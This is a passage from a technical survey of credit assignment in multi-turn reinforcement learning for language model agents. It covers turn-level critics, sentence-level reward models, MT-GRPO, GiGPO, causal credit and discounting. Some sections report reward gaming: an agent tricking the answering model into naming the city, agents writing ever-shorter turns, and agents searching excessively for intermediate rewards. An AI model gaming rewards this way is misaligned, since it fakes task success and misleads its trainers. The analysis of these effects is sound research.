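A discount of 0.95 per turn gives a horizon of roughly $1/(1-0.95)=20$ turns. If each turn has 64 tokens, the equivalent discount per token is $0.95^{1/64}\approx0.9992$, and the horizon is about 1,250 tokens. A token-level critic has to pass values back through all those steps, and its errors can accumulate.

Zhou and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the mean squared error of the estimated advantages. In the informal version, the worst-case bound for a token-level critic is larger than the bound for a turn-level critic by a factor of

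$$\gamma\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of a turn. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$ the factor is $0.95\times8=7.6$. The full version in their appendix has an extra $L^{1/4}$ in one term of the token-level bound, which puts the factor between 7.6 and about 21.5.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The policy stays fixed while the critic learns from independent batches of recorded data.
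- The critic can represent the exact target that a TD update produces from any value function it can represent, a condition called Bellman completeness.
- The data cover every turn the policy might write, and none is too rare compared with how often the policy writes it.
- All turns have the same length after padding, and the token-level discount is $\gamma^{1/L}$.

Treating turns as actions makes these conditions no harder to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues prove that a class of critics that is complete for tokens is also complete for turns. They also prove that the coverage condition is identical at both levels because turns and tokens divide up the same recorded episodes, even though there are far more possible turns than tokens.

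The factor of 7.6 compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't mean that a token-level critic makes 7.6 times the error in practice. It also leaves out the variance that broadcasting adds when ArCHer runs without the baseline, so a more accurate critic doesn't guarantee more accurate token updates.

### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer on five tasks:

| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
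|---|---|---|
| Detective Game | Solves a murder in a text adventure of up to 60 steps | Points for milestones, up to 360 |
| Twenty Questions | Finds one of 157 hidden words with yes/no questions | −1 per question, 0 for the correct guess |
| Twenty Questions Subset | Plays the same game with 10 hidden words | Same |
| Guess My City | Finds one of 100 cities with open questions | Same |
| WebShop | Buys a product that fits an instruction, in up to 10 steps | 0 to 1, by similarity to the request |

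The policy was GPT-2, a language model with about 100 million parameters, and the critic was built on RoBERTa-base, which encodes text but doesn't generate it. In the guessing games, another small language model answered the questions. Every method started from a policy trained to imitate mediocre play. The learning curves show the median of three training runs.

The baselines were token-level PPO, filtered imitation and CHAI. Filtered imitation trains the policy on the best 10% of recent episodes. Zhou and colleagues adapted CHAI to learn from new episodes and gave it five candidates per turn, which made it about four times as slow as ArCHer.

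ArCHer achieved the best final results on four tasks and matched the best baseline on the Detective Game. CHAI often improved faster at first but then levelled off, as one would expect from its frozen policy. Filtered imitation also converged quickly and stopped improving. On WebShop, the GPT-2 agent outscored the much larger GPT-3.5 with two kinds of prompt. However, the GPT-2 agent had trained on the 100 instructions used for the comparison, while GPT-3.5 was only prompted.

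ArCHer is best known for needing about 100 times fewer samples than on-policy methods. The figure comes from Twenty Questions, where PPO took more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return just above −17, and ArCHer reached that level with fewer than 1,000. ArCHer could keep learning from old games, while PPO needed at least 1,024 new ones for each stable update.

A return of −17 is a low bar, however, because the minimum is −20 and plain imitation scored −16.8 in the offline experiments. The published settings also make the sample count hard to interpret. ArCHer played 128 games per round and left the policy unchanged for the first 20 rounds of this task, a total of 2,560 games. If a sample is one game, ArCHer passed −17 before its policy had changed. The learning curves show a large advantage over PPO, but "100 times" is a poor measure of it.

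### What contributed to the gains

Zhou and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time. With a buffer of only the latest 48 episodes, training on Guess My City was unstable. Larger buffers made it steadier, until extra size made no difference. When they trained the critic on complete observed returns instead of TD targets, it learned faster at first but didn't improve reliably, probably because the complete return of an old episode depends on how an old policy finished it.

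The token-level baseline greatly improved results on Guess My City, where questions are longer and more varied than in the other tasks. It required another GPT-2 model and 60 extra updates per round, which may not be worthwhile when turns are short.

Both the buffer and the baseline experiments used Guess My City, where the agent learned to trick the answering model into naming the city. Zhou and colleagues blocked answers that contained the name, but in some of their sample dialogues from the end of training, the agent still falls into repeating the same question, and in one the answering model eventually replies "Yes". Some of the measured gains on this task may therefore come from exploiting the answering model rather than from better questions.

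A larger policy, Mistral 7B, learned Twenty Questions Subset much faster than GPT-2, even without initial imitation training. This shows that the method can train a 7-billion-parameter model, but the game has only ten possible answers.

The offline experiments used the full Twenty Questions game, with 1,280 test games across five random seeds for ArCHer and filtered imitation:

| Training method | Average return |
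|---|---|
| IQL critic, AWR policy update | −14.1 |
| Critic trained on the next recorded turn, AWR policy update | −14.5 |
| IQL critic, REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| Filtered imitation | −15.4 |
| Plain imitation | −16.8 |
| IQL critic, REINFORCE alone | −20 |

REINFORCE on its own fell to the lowest possible score, because nothing stopped the policy from moving to turns that the data didn't cover. The best version beat filtered imitation by 1.3 questions per game. Zhou and colleagues call this study preliminary, and they didn't compare against the strongest offline methods of the time.

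### What the comparison with PPO leaves open

Unlike PPO, ArCHer reuses old episodes and has a critic that values turns instead of tokens. The online results don't separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a token-level critic with the same replay buffer would help separate them, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't get one based on the deep Q-network, a standard method, to score above zero. That failure is consistent with their argument for turn-level critics, but it could also reflect poor tuning.

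Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare ArCHer with GRPO or any other method that grades a group of attempts by their outcomes, so their experiments can't show whether ArCHer beats what is now the usual form of outcome-only training. Nearly all the experiments used a policy of about 100 million parameters, 300 times smaller than the 30-billion-parameter models in recent work. ArCHer needed far fewer episodes than PPO but still needed thousands, which they note is too many for learning from live conversations with people, where only about 100 may be available.

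### Which later systems kept the off-policy critic?

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), four of whom had co-written ArCHer, introduced a simpler method in *DigiRL*, which trained agents to operate Android phones. They objected that methods like ArCHer need many models, including the delayed copies, and can be slow to converge and sensitive to their settings. DigiRL has no $Q$ model. It estimates a turn's advantage by combining the final outcome with a one-step TD error, then trains the agent to imitate turns whose estimated advantage is above a threshold.

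Eight months later, most of the same group returned to using $Q$. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first trained the critic's underlying vision-language model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen, then froze it. It then applied ArCHer's two critic losses to recorded phone episodes, training only small output layers that held about 1% of the critic's parameters. On the web-shopping test tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 58.0% of the time, against 47.6% for DigiRL trained offline. Replacing TD learning with regression on complete returns lowered Digi-Q's success rate to 37.5%, which supports ArCHer's choice of TD.

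Digi-Q dropped ArCHer's policy update, though. It has a frozen policy write 16 candidate turns and trains the agent to imitate the one with the highest $Q$, provided that its advantage is positive. This resembles CHAI's reranking, except that the agent learns from the chosen turn. Bai and colleagues compared several policy updates with the same critic:

| Policy update | Success rate on web shopping (%) |
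|---|---|
| None (the policy that collected the data) | 25.0 |
| AWR | 19.4 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5 |
| Imitate the best of 16 | 58.0 |

How the critic's values reached the tokens thus mattered at least as much as having the critic. The table's ranking also conflicts with ArCHer's offline results, where AWR did best and REINFORCE collapsed. The tasks, models and data all differ, so neither ranking is likely to hold in every setting.

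*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) follows ArCHer's offline recipe more directly. It combines an utterance-level IQL critic with AWR and adds a level of subgoals.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as ArCHer, argues that a newly added value layer generalises poorly when training data are limited. Its critic learns the advantage of a turn directly from pairs of better and worse episodes, and computes it from the language model's token probabilities. The critic is also given the reference solution, which the agent is not. On a collaborative programming task, the agent succeeded 40.4% of the time, compared with 36.2% when the critic used a new regression layer. A value function that predicted final success was worse than this critic at choosing between candidate turns. Neither alternative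 used TD learning, so the experiments are evidence against adding a value layer but don't test ArCHer's critic directly.

REFUEL, another method for multi-turn dialogue, has no separate critic. According to *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), it trains the policy so that the logarithms of its probability ratios predict future returns.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps off-policy learning but replaces the critic's numerical value with text. The critic learns from single recorded turns to predict what will happen next, and it writes a critique of the agent's action. The model then revises the action and learns to imitate the revision. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the version with a replay buffer scored 0.58, against 0.52 for PPO and 0.49 for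 GRPO, with half as many new episodes per update. The ArCHer experiments lack such a comparison with a group-based method like GRPO. However, the gain here can't be credited to a numerical critic like ArCHer's, because both the critic's output and the policy update are different.

Most language model training no longer uses critics, and Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Developers can usually restart a task and sample many attempts easily, so group averages are a good substitute for a critic, and a full-sized critic doubles the memory needed. The memory problem has eased with designs such as Digi-Q's small output layers and the shared lightweight critic in *VETTA* (2026), which predicts values for both turns and tokens. But restarts are rarely easy in the live settings for which Zhou and colleagues designed ArCHer.

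## Where else can rewards for sentences and turns come from?

ArCHer's critic learns the value of a turn from the rewards that follow it, which takes thousands of episodes. Developers can also score a sentence or turn by training a model on preferences, checking the turn's result, giving a critic the correct answer, or comparing attempts that reached the same point. None of these methods needs TD learning, but the score may not match the turn's advantage.

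### A reward model that scores sentences

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to score responses by training on pairs in which one response was preferred. Most reward models score only the complete response. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that scores each sentence but is trained on the same preferences between whole responses.

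They first split the response into sentences with SaT, a pretrained segmentation model. Punctuation rules are unreliable for this because a dot may be a decimal point or part of a line of code. They then added a marker after each sentence.

The reward model outputs a score at each marker, but that score covers all the text so far. The reward for sentence $c_i$ in a response to prompt $x$ is therefore a difference:

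$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\dots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

This has the form of a TD error with $\gamma=1$ and no immediate reward, where the reward model's score replaces the critic's prediction.

Because the labels compare whole responses, training needs a single score for each response $y$. Adding up the differences with equal weights would cancel all the intermediate scores and leave an ordinary whole-response model. Qiu and colleagues instead use attention to give each sentence its own weight:

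$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat r(c_i),\qquad w_i\propto\exp(q^\top k_i)$$

The vector $q$ comes from the whole response and $k_i$ from the text up to sentence $i$. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the other.

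Suppose the scores after the prompt and after each of three sentences are 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.7. The differences are +0.6, +0.4 and −0.3. Multiplying them by weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives the sentences rewards of 0.12, 0.12 and −0.15. For policy training, each reward is placed on the last token of its sentence, and a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Before the penalty, the tokens in the three sentences have advantages of 0.09, −0.03 and −0.15. The second sentence has a negative advantage because the third sentence's negative reward is larger than its own positive one.

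Qiu and colleagues compared three 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. These are the percentages correct:

| Scores given to | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 92.30 | 60.96 | 77.03 | 81.83 | 78.00 |
| Tokens | 94.69 | 55.70 | 70.68 | 84.42 | 76.37 |
| Sentences | 94.97 | 61.84 | 77.24 | 88.89 | 80.72 |

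Most of the improvement over the whole-response model came from reasoning. When every sentence had the same weight, average accuracy fell to 78.00, matching the whole-response model, as expected from the algebra.

They also used the reward models to train versions of a 3-billion-parameter chatbot. On 805 prompts, an AI judge preferred the version trained on sentence rewards to the one trained on whole-response rewards 58.5% of the time. Correcting for response length lowered this to 51.4%, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The judge preferred the sentence-reward version to the one trained on token rewards 53.4% of the time, or 62.8% after the same correction.

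Taking score differences from an ordinary whole-response model is simpler but works less well, because that model has never learned to score unfinished text. The chatbot trained on sentence rewards beat one trained this way 76.5% of the time, or 59.5% after the length correction. Poor segmentation also hurts performance. A chatbot trained with the smallest version of SaT won only 39% of comparisons against one trained with the standard version. Even an accurate preference model predicts which text people like, which may differ from what makes a task succeed.

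### Checking each turn

For some turns, a program can check whether a command ran or a search found the answer. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how to use such checks in training. In its simplest task, an agent searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. The search turn earns 0.2 if the command runs and 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the results. The final turn earns 1.0 for an exact answer, 0.5 for containing an accepted answer and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

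Wei and colleagues distinguish three formulations. A terminal reward covers only the final outcome. A delayed reward adds the turn rewards to the outcome and pays everything at the end. Per-turn rewards pay for each turn when it finishes. If both turns go perfectly, PPO would place the rewards above as follows:

| Formulation | Last token of the search turn | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
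| Terminal | 0 | 1.9 |
| Delayed | 0 | 2.6 |
| Per-turn | 0.7 | 1.9 |

All other tokens receive 0, apart from any drift penalty. Delayed and per-turn rewards have the same total, but when rewards are delayed, the answer's return includes the 0.7 that the search had already earned. An exact critic would subtract this amount, but a critic that is still learning may not, and the error then becomes part of the answer's advantage.

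GRPO has no critic, so Wei and colleagues compare several attempts at each turn instead. In their variant, MT-GRPO, the agent tries $G$ actions from the same state at every turn before the last. Normalising the turn rewards within each group gives a turn advantage $A^I$, and normalising the final rewards gives an outcome advantage $A^O$. In an episode of $K$ turns, every token of turn $k$ receives

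$$\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^I_l+\alpha^{K-k}A^O$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns. In the trivia task, take $\alpha=0.5$ and suppose a good search has $A^I=+1$ but the agent then answers badly, so $A^O=-1$. The search tokens receive +0.5 and the answer tokens −1, whereas GRPO with a terminal reward would give all of them −1.

Branching at every turn takes $G^{K-1}$ attempts, the exponential growth to which Liu and colleagues objected. That was 21 attempts for the two-turn task but would be 9,261 for four turns. Branching also requires all attempts to have the same number of turns, and PPO avoids both restrictions.

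Giving the same rewards at different times made a large difference. In the trivia task, MT-GRPO gave exact answers to 50.1% of questions, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with delayed rewards. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which boxes can be pushed but not pulled, PPO solved 65.6% of puzzles with per-turn rewards and 50.8% with delayed ones.

A check measures only what its designer thought to test. A check that looks for the correct answer in the search results requires knowing that answer in advance, and it can reward an irrelevant page that happens to contain an answer like "1954". A search that reveals only what to look up next gets no reward for its results, even if it was essential. For searches over several turns, Wei and colleagues replaced the program with a language model judge that was given the correct answer, so those rewards also depend on how the judge scores each turn.

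### Giving the critic the answer

SWEET-RL uses the reference answer to train a critic. Zhou et al. tested it on ColBench, a benchmark they built in which an agent works with a simulated colleague. In the programming tasks, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask for missing details. The colleague is a language model that can read the reference code. The agent succeeds only if its function passes ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the agent drafts a web page and the colleague describes how it differs from a reference page. The reward is the visual similarity between the final page and the reference.

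For a better (+) and a worse (−) recorded episode of the same task, with turn $u_t$ in conversation $s_t$ and reference solution $c$, the critic's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^+,u_t^+,c)-\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^-,u_t^-,c)\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the sum of an episode's turn advantages as its score and $\beta$ as a scaling factor. The critic's advantage for a turn with $L$ tokens is

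$$A_\theta(s,u,c)=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s,y_{<i},c)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the critic, not the agent, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the critic from before training. A turn gets a high advantage if training has made its tokens more likely on average.

The sum is a sensible score because, if the environment's responses are deterministic, the true advantages of an episode add up to its return minus the value of the starting state, which is the same for both episodes and cancels. But the loss depends only on each episode's total, so a split of +0.6 and 0 between two turns fits a pair of episodes as well as +0.3 and +0.3. The critic has to learn the right split from patterns across many episodes.

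To train the agent, Zhou and colleagues sample 16 possible turns at each point in a recorded conversation and rank them with the critic. They pick one at random from the top half and one from the bottom half. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the higher-ranked turn more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. DPO uses the log-probability of the whole turn, so all tokens in a turn get the same weight, as in broadcasting.

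These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Programming success (%) | Design win rate against GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Imitation of successful episodes | 28.2 | 38.6 |
| DPO on whole episodes | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 48.2 |

Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL's success rate on programming fell to 31.2%, below that of DPO on whole episodes. SWEET-RL also needed enough data to train its critic. With 3,000 recorded episodes, it reached 27.6%, compared with 30.6% for whole-episode DPO, but with 9,000 it reached 41.6%, compared with 30.9%.

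A critic that is given the answer can overrate a lucky guess. Suppose a task description doesn't specify whether a function should keep duplicates, and half of such tasks require it. Guessing "keep" succeeds in half the tasks, while asking the colleague first always succeeds. When the guess is right, the critic rates it as highly as the question. But over all tasks, its ratings average 0.5 for the guess and 1 for the question. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that exact advantages computed with hidden information still give the correct policy gradient on average. The proof doesn't directly cover SWEET-RL, which uses a learned critic and trains the agent with DPO on ranked turns.

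### Comparing actions from the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) needs neither a critic nor a reference solution. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that when an agent attempts a task several times, it often returns to the same web page or room. GiGPO groups all the actions taken from each repeated state and compares their discounted returns:

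$$A^S(u_t)=\frac{R_t-\mathrm{mean}(\text{returns in the group})}{F},\qquad A(u_t)=A^E+\omega A^S(u_t)$$

$A^E$ is the episode's advantage, calculated as in GRPO. The divisor $F$ is either the standard deviation or 1. The coefficient $\omega$ weights the step comparison, and Feng and colleagues set it to 1.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with two WebShop episodes but give no numbers. The following example uses a similar pair of episodes for the shopping agent, with $\gamma=0.9$ per turn and $F=1$. Both episodes start with the same search and reach the same results page. In the first, the agent opens the second bed on the list, finds that it is the wrong size, goes back, opens the first bed, buys it and receives a reward of 1. In the second, the agent goes to the next page of results, eventually buys an unsuitable bed and receives a reward of 0. The episode advantages are +0.5 and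 −0.5.

| State | Action | Return | $A^S$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Search (episode 1) | 0.656 | +0.328 | +0.828 |
| Start | Search (episode 2) | 0 | −0.328 | −0.828 |
| Results page | Open second bed (episode 1) | 0.729 | +0.186 | +0.686 |
| Results page | Open first bed (episode 1) | 0.9 | +0.357 | +0.857 |
| Results page | Next page (episode 2) | 0 | −0.543 | −1.043 |

The step advantages rank the clicks on the results page sensibly, whereas GRPO would have given both clicks in the first episode the same advantage. But the click on the wrong bed still gets a positive step advantage, because the agent recovered from it. Without the discount ($\gamma=1$), both clicks would have a return of 1 and the same step advantage. The two identical searches receive opposite credit, and this noise averages out only over more attempts.

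All other states in the example occur once. Each forms a group of one, with no other turn to compare against, so its step advantage is 0 and the turn receives only the episode advantage. Feng and colleagues point out that GiGPO becomes GRPO if no states repeat. In practice, attempts at the same task always share the starting state, so the first turn still gets a step comparison.

Repeated states were common in ALFWorld. With eight attempts per task, the share of groups with only one member stayed below 35% throughout training. Early on, more than 20% of groups had ten or more members, partly because the untrained agent kept returning to the same states. Later, most groups had six to eight members because the agent behaved consistently across attempts. Large groups aren't necessarily informative, though. If all eight attempts take the same action from a state, comparing their returns doesn't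 show whether another action would be better.

GiGPO adds about half a second to training iterations of 363 seconds, and it beat GRPO in Feng and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld and WebShop. But on a live website, a changing advertisement or timestamp could stop two otherwise identical pages from matching, so Feng and colleagues suggest approximate matching. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of GiGPO that groups states with the same meaning. Looser matching creates more groups but risks combining states in which different actions are best.

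### Does this credit measure cause?

A turn can receive high credit without having caused the success. To measure what an action caused, Zhang proposes restoring the state before the action, running the episode once with that action $a$ and once with a reference action $a'$, and comparing the rewards:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[R(a)-R(a')\big],\qquad a'\sim q$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the reference action. Both runs must start from the same full state and use the same rules for continuing and rewarding the episode. Zhang proves that the average difference over such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$.

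The credit $\Delta$ depends on the reference action. Suppose opening the first bed leads to success 80% of the time, going to the next page 50%, and leaving the shop never. Opening the bed then has a credit of +0.3 if the reference is going to the next page, and +0.8 if it is leaving. If the agent's own policy chooses the reference action and finishes both episodes, $\Delta$ is the ordinary advantage, $Q-V$.

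Without restoring the state, even the sign of the credit can be impossible to determine. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable that decides the action. Suppose a web page has two equally likely layouts, A and B, but the text log doesn't record which one appeared. The agent clicks left in layout A and right in layout B, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

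| World | Clicking left works in | Clicking right works in | Effect of left compared with right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both layouts | B only | +0.5 |
| 2 | A only | Both layouts | −0.5 |

In both worlds, the log contains equal numbers of left and right clicks, all successful, so more data of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. Restoring a page with layout A and clicking right would show which world we are in, because that click works only in world 2.

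Zhang sorts claims about credit into four levels of evidence. The strongest evidence comes from restoring a state and running alternatives from it. The second level is comparisons of logged actions, which can support causal claims if nothing hidden affects both the choice of action and the result, and if each action had some chance of being taken. The third level is alternatives that a model imagines, as in HCAPO, where a language model reviews a finished episode and writes different versions of its turns. The weakest evidence is a prediction or proxy, such as the output of a critic or reward model.

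By this standard, the sentence scores and the critics in SWEET-RL and ArCHer are proxies. A check can establish for certain that a search found the answer, but its reward is still a proxy for how much the search contributed to the final result. GiGPO compares logged actions, and it can match states that differ in important ways. In the example, the agent has already ruled out the second bed when it returns to the results page. That knowledge affects its next click and its chance of success, yet GiGPO treats the two visits as the same state. Zhang says that GiGPO's better scores do not by themselves show that it identifies what each step caused.

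VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, estimates the values of partly written solutions by continuing from them, but Zhang warns that feeding the same text back into a model may not recreate its exact internal state. Zhang recommends repeating the same action from the same restored point to see how much the results still vary. Proxies can still be useful for training if improving the proxy also improves the final result.

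### Gaming intermediate rewards

An agent can learn to collect intermediate rewards without getting better at the task. When Zhou and colleagues removed the division by length $L$ from the critic's advantage formula in SWEET-RL, the agent wrote shorter and shorter responses, and its programming success fell to 3.6%, from 22.4% before training. They describe this as a collapse and don't call it gaming, but a likely explanation is that the changed reward favored short turns. If the log-ratio averages −0.1 per token, a turn of 10 tokens scores −1 and a turn of 50 tokens scores −5, whatever they contain. Dividing by length gives both turns −0.1 and removes the incentive to be brief.

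Rewards for useful searches can encourage an agent to search too much. Wei and colleagues' judge gives a search turn 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.3 for finding relevant information. With a limit of four turns, an agent could make three useful searches before answering and receive 1.2, more than the 1.0 for a correct answer. The judge therefore subtracts 0.1 times the number of searches so far, which reduces the total for three useful searches to 0.6. Without this penalty, the agent searched excessively or erratically and training became unstable. Tripling the penalty also lowered accuracy. With the tripled penalty, a second search lowers the agent's total reward by 0.2 even if it finds something relevant, which discourages searches that a question may need.

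Wei and colleagues also suspect gaming in a version of PPO that trains on each turn as a separate example. With per-turn rewards, this version often earned high turn rewards but averaged 29.3% correct answers on seven question sets, compared with 44.7% for PPO on whole episodes. However, splitting episodes into turns also lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 33.5% when the only reward was for the outcome. Gaming may explain why the loss was larger with turn rewards, but it can't explain most of the loss.

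One safeguard is to include the final outcome in every turn's credit, as MT-GRPO and GiGPO do. This works only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Otherwise, the turn rewards alone determine MT-GRPO's update.

Another remedy changes how step rewards combine. Zhang describes PURE, a method for reasoning tasks that values a state by the worst reward still to come instead of the sum of future rewards. If the remaining steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 1.9 and the minimum is 0.1. Adding five safe but pointless steps at 0.9 each would raise the sum to 6.4 but leave the minimum at 0.1. The agent can no longer make up for a mistake by adding easy steps, but one wrongly low score can now determine the value of every state before it.

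## Should rewards be discounted per token or per turn?

Developers who discount rewards must choose whether to apply the discount factor $\gamma$ at every token or only between turns. The choice makes no difference when $\gamma=1$, but it can determine what the agent learns when $\gamma$ is even slightly below 1.

### How quickly a per-token discount adds up

A discount of 0.99 per token leaves only $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$ of a reward after a 200-token turn. Suppose an agent can either reason for 200 tokens and always answer correctly, or make a four-token guess that is right 20% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the reasoned answer is worth about 0.13 and the guess about 0.19, so training favours the guess.

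Early turns also lose almost all their signal. If the last turn of an episode has 2,000 tokens, the final reward shrinks to about two billionths of its size by the start of that turn, and earlier turns receive even less.

A discount of 0.95 per turn leaves 95% of the reward after each turn, whether the turn has four tokens or 2,000. To get the same effect over $L$ tokens, a per-token discount $g$ must satisfy $g^L=\gamma$, so

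$$g=\gamma^{1/L}$$

A per-token discount $g$ matches a per-turn discount $\gamma$ over a turn of $L$ tokens when $g=\gamma^{1/L}$. For $\gamma=0.95$ and $L=64$, $g$ is about 0.9992, the value underlying Zhou and colleagues' comparison of critics. But this $g$ matches the per-turn discount only for turns of exactly 64 tokens. It leaves 99.7% of the reward after a four-token turn and 20% after a 2,000-token one. If turns vary in length, no single per-token discount can reproduce a per-turn discount.

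In their Turn-PPO paper, Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO must keep both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1.0, because even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and causes training to diverge. When they treated each turn as a single action, they could lower both. On WebShop, with a model that reasons at length, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ worked best.

### Why discounting inside a turn changes the problem

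Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, worked out exactly what a per-token discount does. They used two discounts, $\gamma_w$ between tokens of the same turn and $\gamma_a$ between turns. The naive method sets them equal. If $V(s,y_{\le j})$ is the value after the agent has written $j$ of the turn's $L$ tokens, the naive update is

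$$V(s,y_{\le j})\leftarrow\begin{cases}\gamma_w V(s,y_{\le j+1}) & \text{if } j<L\\ r+\gamma_a V(s') & \text{if } j=L\end{cases}$$

Applying the first line repeatedly gives

$$V(s,y_{\le j})=\gamma_w^{\,L-j}\,\big(r+\gamma_a V(s')\big)$$

The term in brackets is the value of the complete turn. The factor in front discounts this value once for each token the agent has yet to write, so the error grows with the length of the turn and is zero only when $\gamma_w=1$.

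Discounting per token also makes later tokens count for more. Suppose two beds have 20-token titles that differ only in the size, "queen" or "twin". With $\gamma_w=0.95$, the difference in value between the two words shrinks to 38% of its true amount if the size is the first token, because 19 tokens follow it, but doesn't shrink at all if the size is the last token. Yet the word matters equally in both positions. Wen and colleagues object that the discount assumes later words in a sentence carry more meaning, which is not true of language.

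Their remedy is to set $\gamma_w=1$ and discount only between turns:

$$V(s,y_{\le j})\leftarrow\begin{cases}V(s,y_{\le j+1}) & \text{if } j<L\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{if } j=L\end{cases}$$

They call this the Bellman backup with action decomposition, and prove that optimising tokens with it is consistent with optimising whole actions. Policy optimisation with action decomposition (POAD) is PPO with a critic trained this way. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to a token-level critic whose values include a penalty for drifting from the original model. *MARFT* (2025), which extends the analysis to several agents, also sets $\gamma_w=1$. It adds that token values match the usual action-level values only at the boundaries between actions, because partway through an action the value still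 depends on the text written so far.

Wen, Wan and colleagues compared POAD with the naive version on two kinds of task. In Overcooked, a kitchen game, and VirtualHome, a household simulator, a 7-billion-parameter model chose among about ten actions of 5 to 10 tokens each. In the coding tasks, the agent wrote and debugged programs of up to 128 tokens to classify data from six datasets. POAD learned faster and scored higher, and its lead was consistently larger in the coding tasks, as the formula predicts for longer actions. On Food Preparation, a VirtualHome task about reheating a pancake, they also lowered $\gamma_w$ from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 while holding $\gamma_a$ at 0.95. The naive version fell further behind POAD as $\gamma_w$ decreased.

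The agents trained on Food Preparation then tried related tasks they had not seen. POAD earned a higher average return than the naive version in five of the six tasks with published returns, including laundry (0.70 against 0.57). The naive version did better at washing plates (0.75 against 0.71). The differences on the four tasks with other foods were at most 0.05, so the evidence is stronger for faster learning than for better generalisation.

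Also removing the discount between turns, by setting $\gamma_a=1$ instead of $0.95$, made both POAD and an action-level method called TWOSOME do much worse on Food Preparation. This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that a discount can be harmful inside a turn and useful between turns.

### Two discounts in one calculation

GAE can use separate settings for tokens and turns, a method developers call dual discounting. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, used it to train agents on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Their agents reasoned in text before each of 50 choices. *Verlog* (2025), a training framework for very long episodes, also uses it.

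The calculation starts with a TD error for every token the agent wrote. Let $V_i$ be the critic's prediction just before token $i$, and let $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{out}}$ be the discounts inside and between turns:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{in}}V_{i+1}-V_i & \text{if the turn continues after token } i\\ r+\gamma_{\text{out}}V_{i+1}-V_i & \text{if token } i \text{ ends the turn}\end{cases}$$

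At the end of a turn, $V_{i+1}$ is the prediction after the environment has responded. The environment's own tokens get no TD error because the agent didn't choose them. The advantages then follow from a single pass backwards through the episode:

$$\hat A_i=\delta_i+c_i\hat A_{i+1},\qquad c_i=\begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{in}}\lambda_{\text{in}} & \text{if the turn continues after token } i\\ \gamma_{\text{out}}\lambda_{\text{out}} & \text{if token } i \text{ ends the turn}\end{cases}$$

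Verlog sets both parameters to 1 inside a turn, and uses $\gamma_{\text{out}}=0.99$ and $\lambda_{\text{out}}=0.95$ between turns. Credit therefore passes through a turn at full strength and shrinks by a factor of $0.99\times0.95=0.9405$ at each boundary. In the shopping episode, the critic predicted 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the search and 0.9 after the agent picked a bed, and the purchase earned 1. Working backwards gives:

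| Turn | Sum of the turn's TD errors | Advantage of its first token |
|---|---|---|
| Buy (6 tokens) | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pick a bed (20 tokens) | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.491 | 0.491 + 0.9405 × 0.1 = 0.585 |
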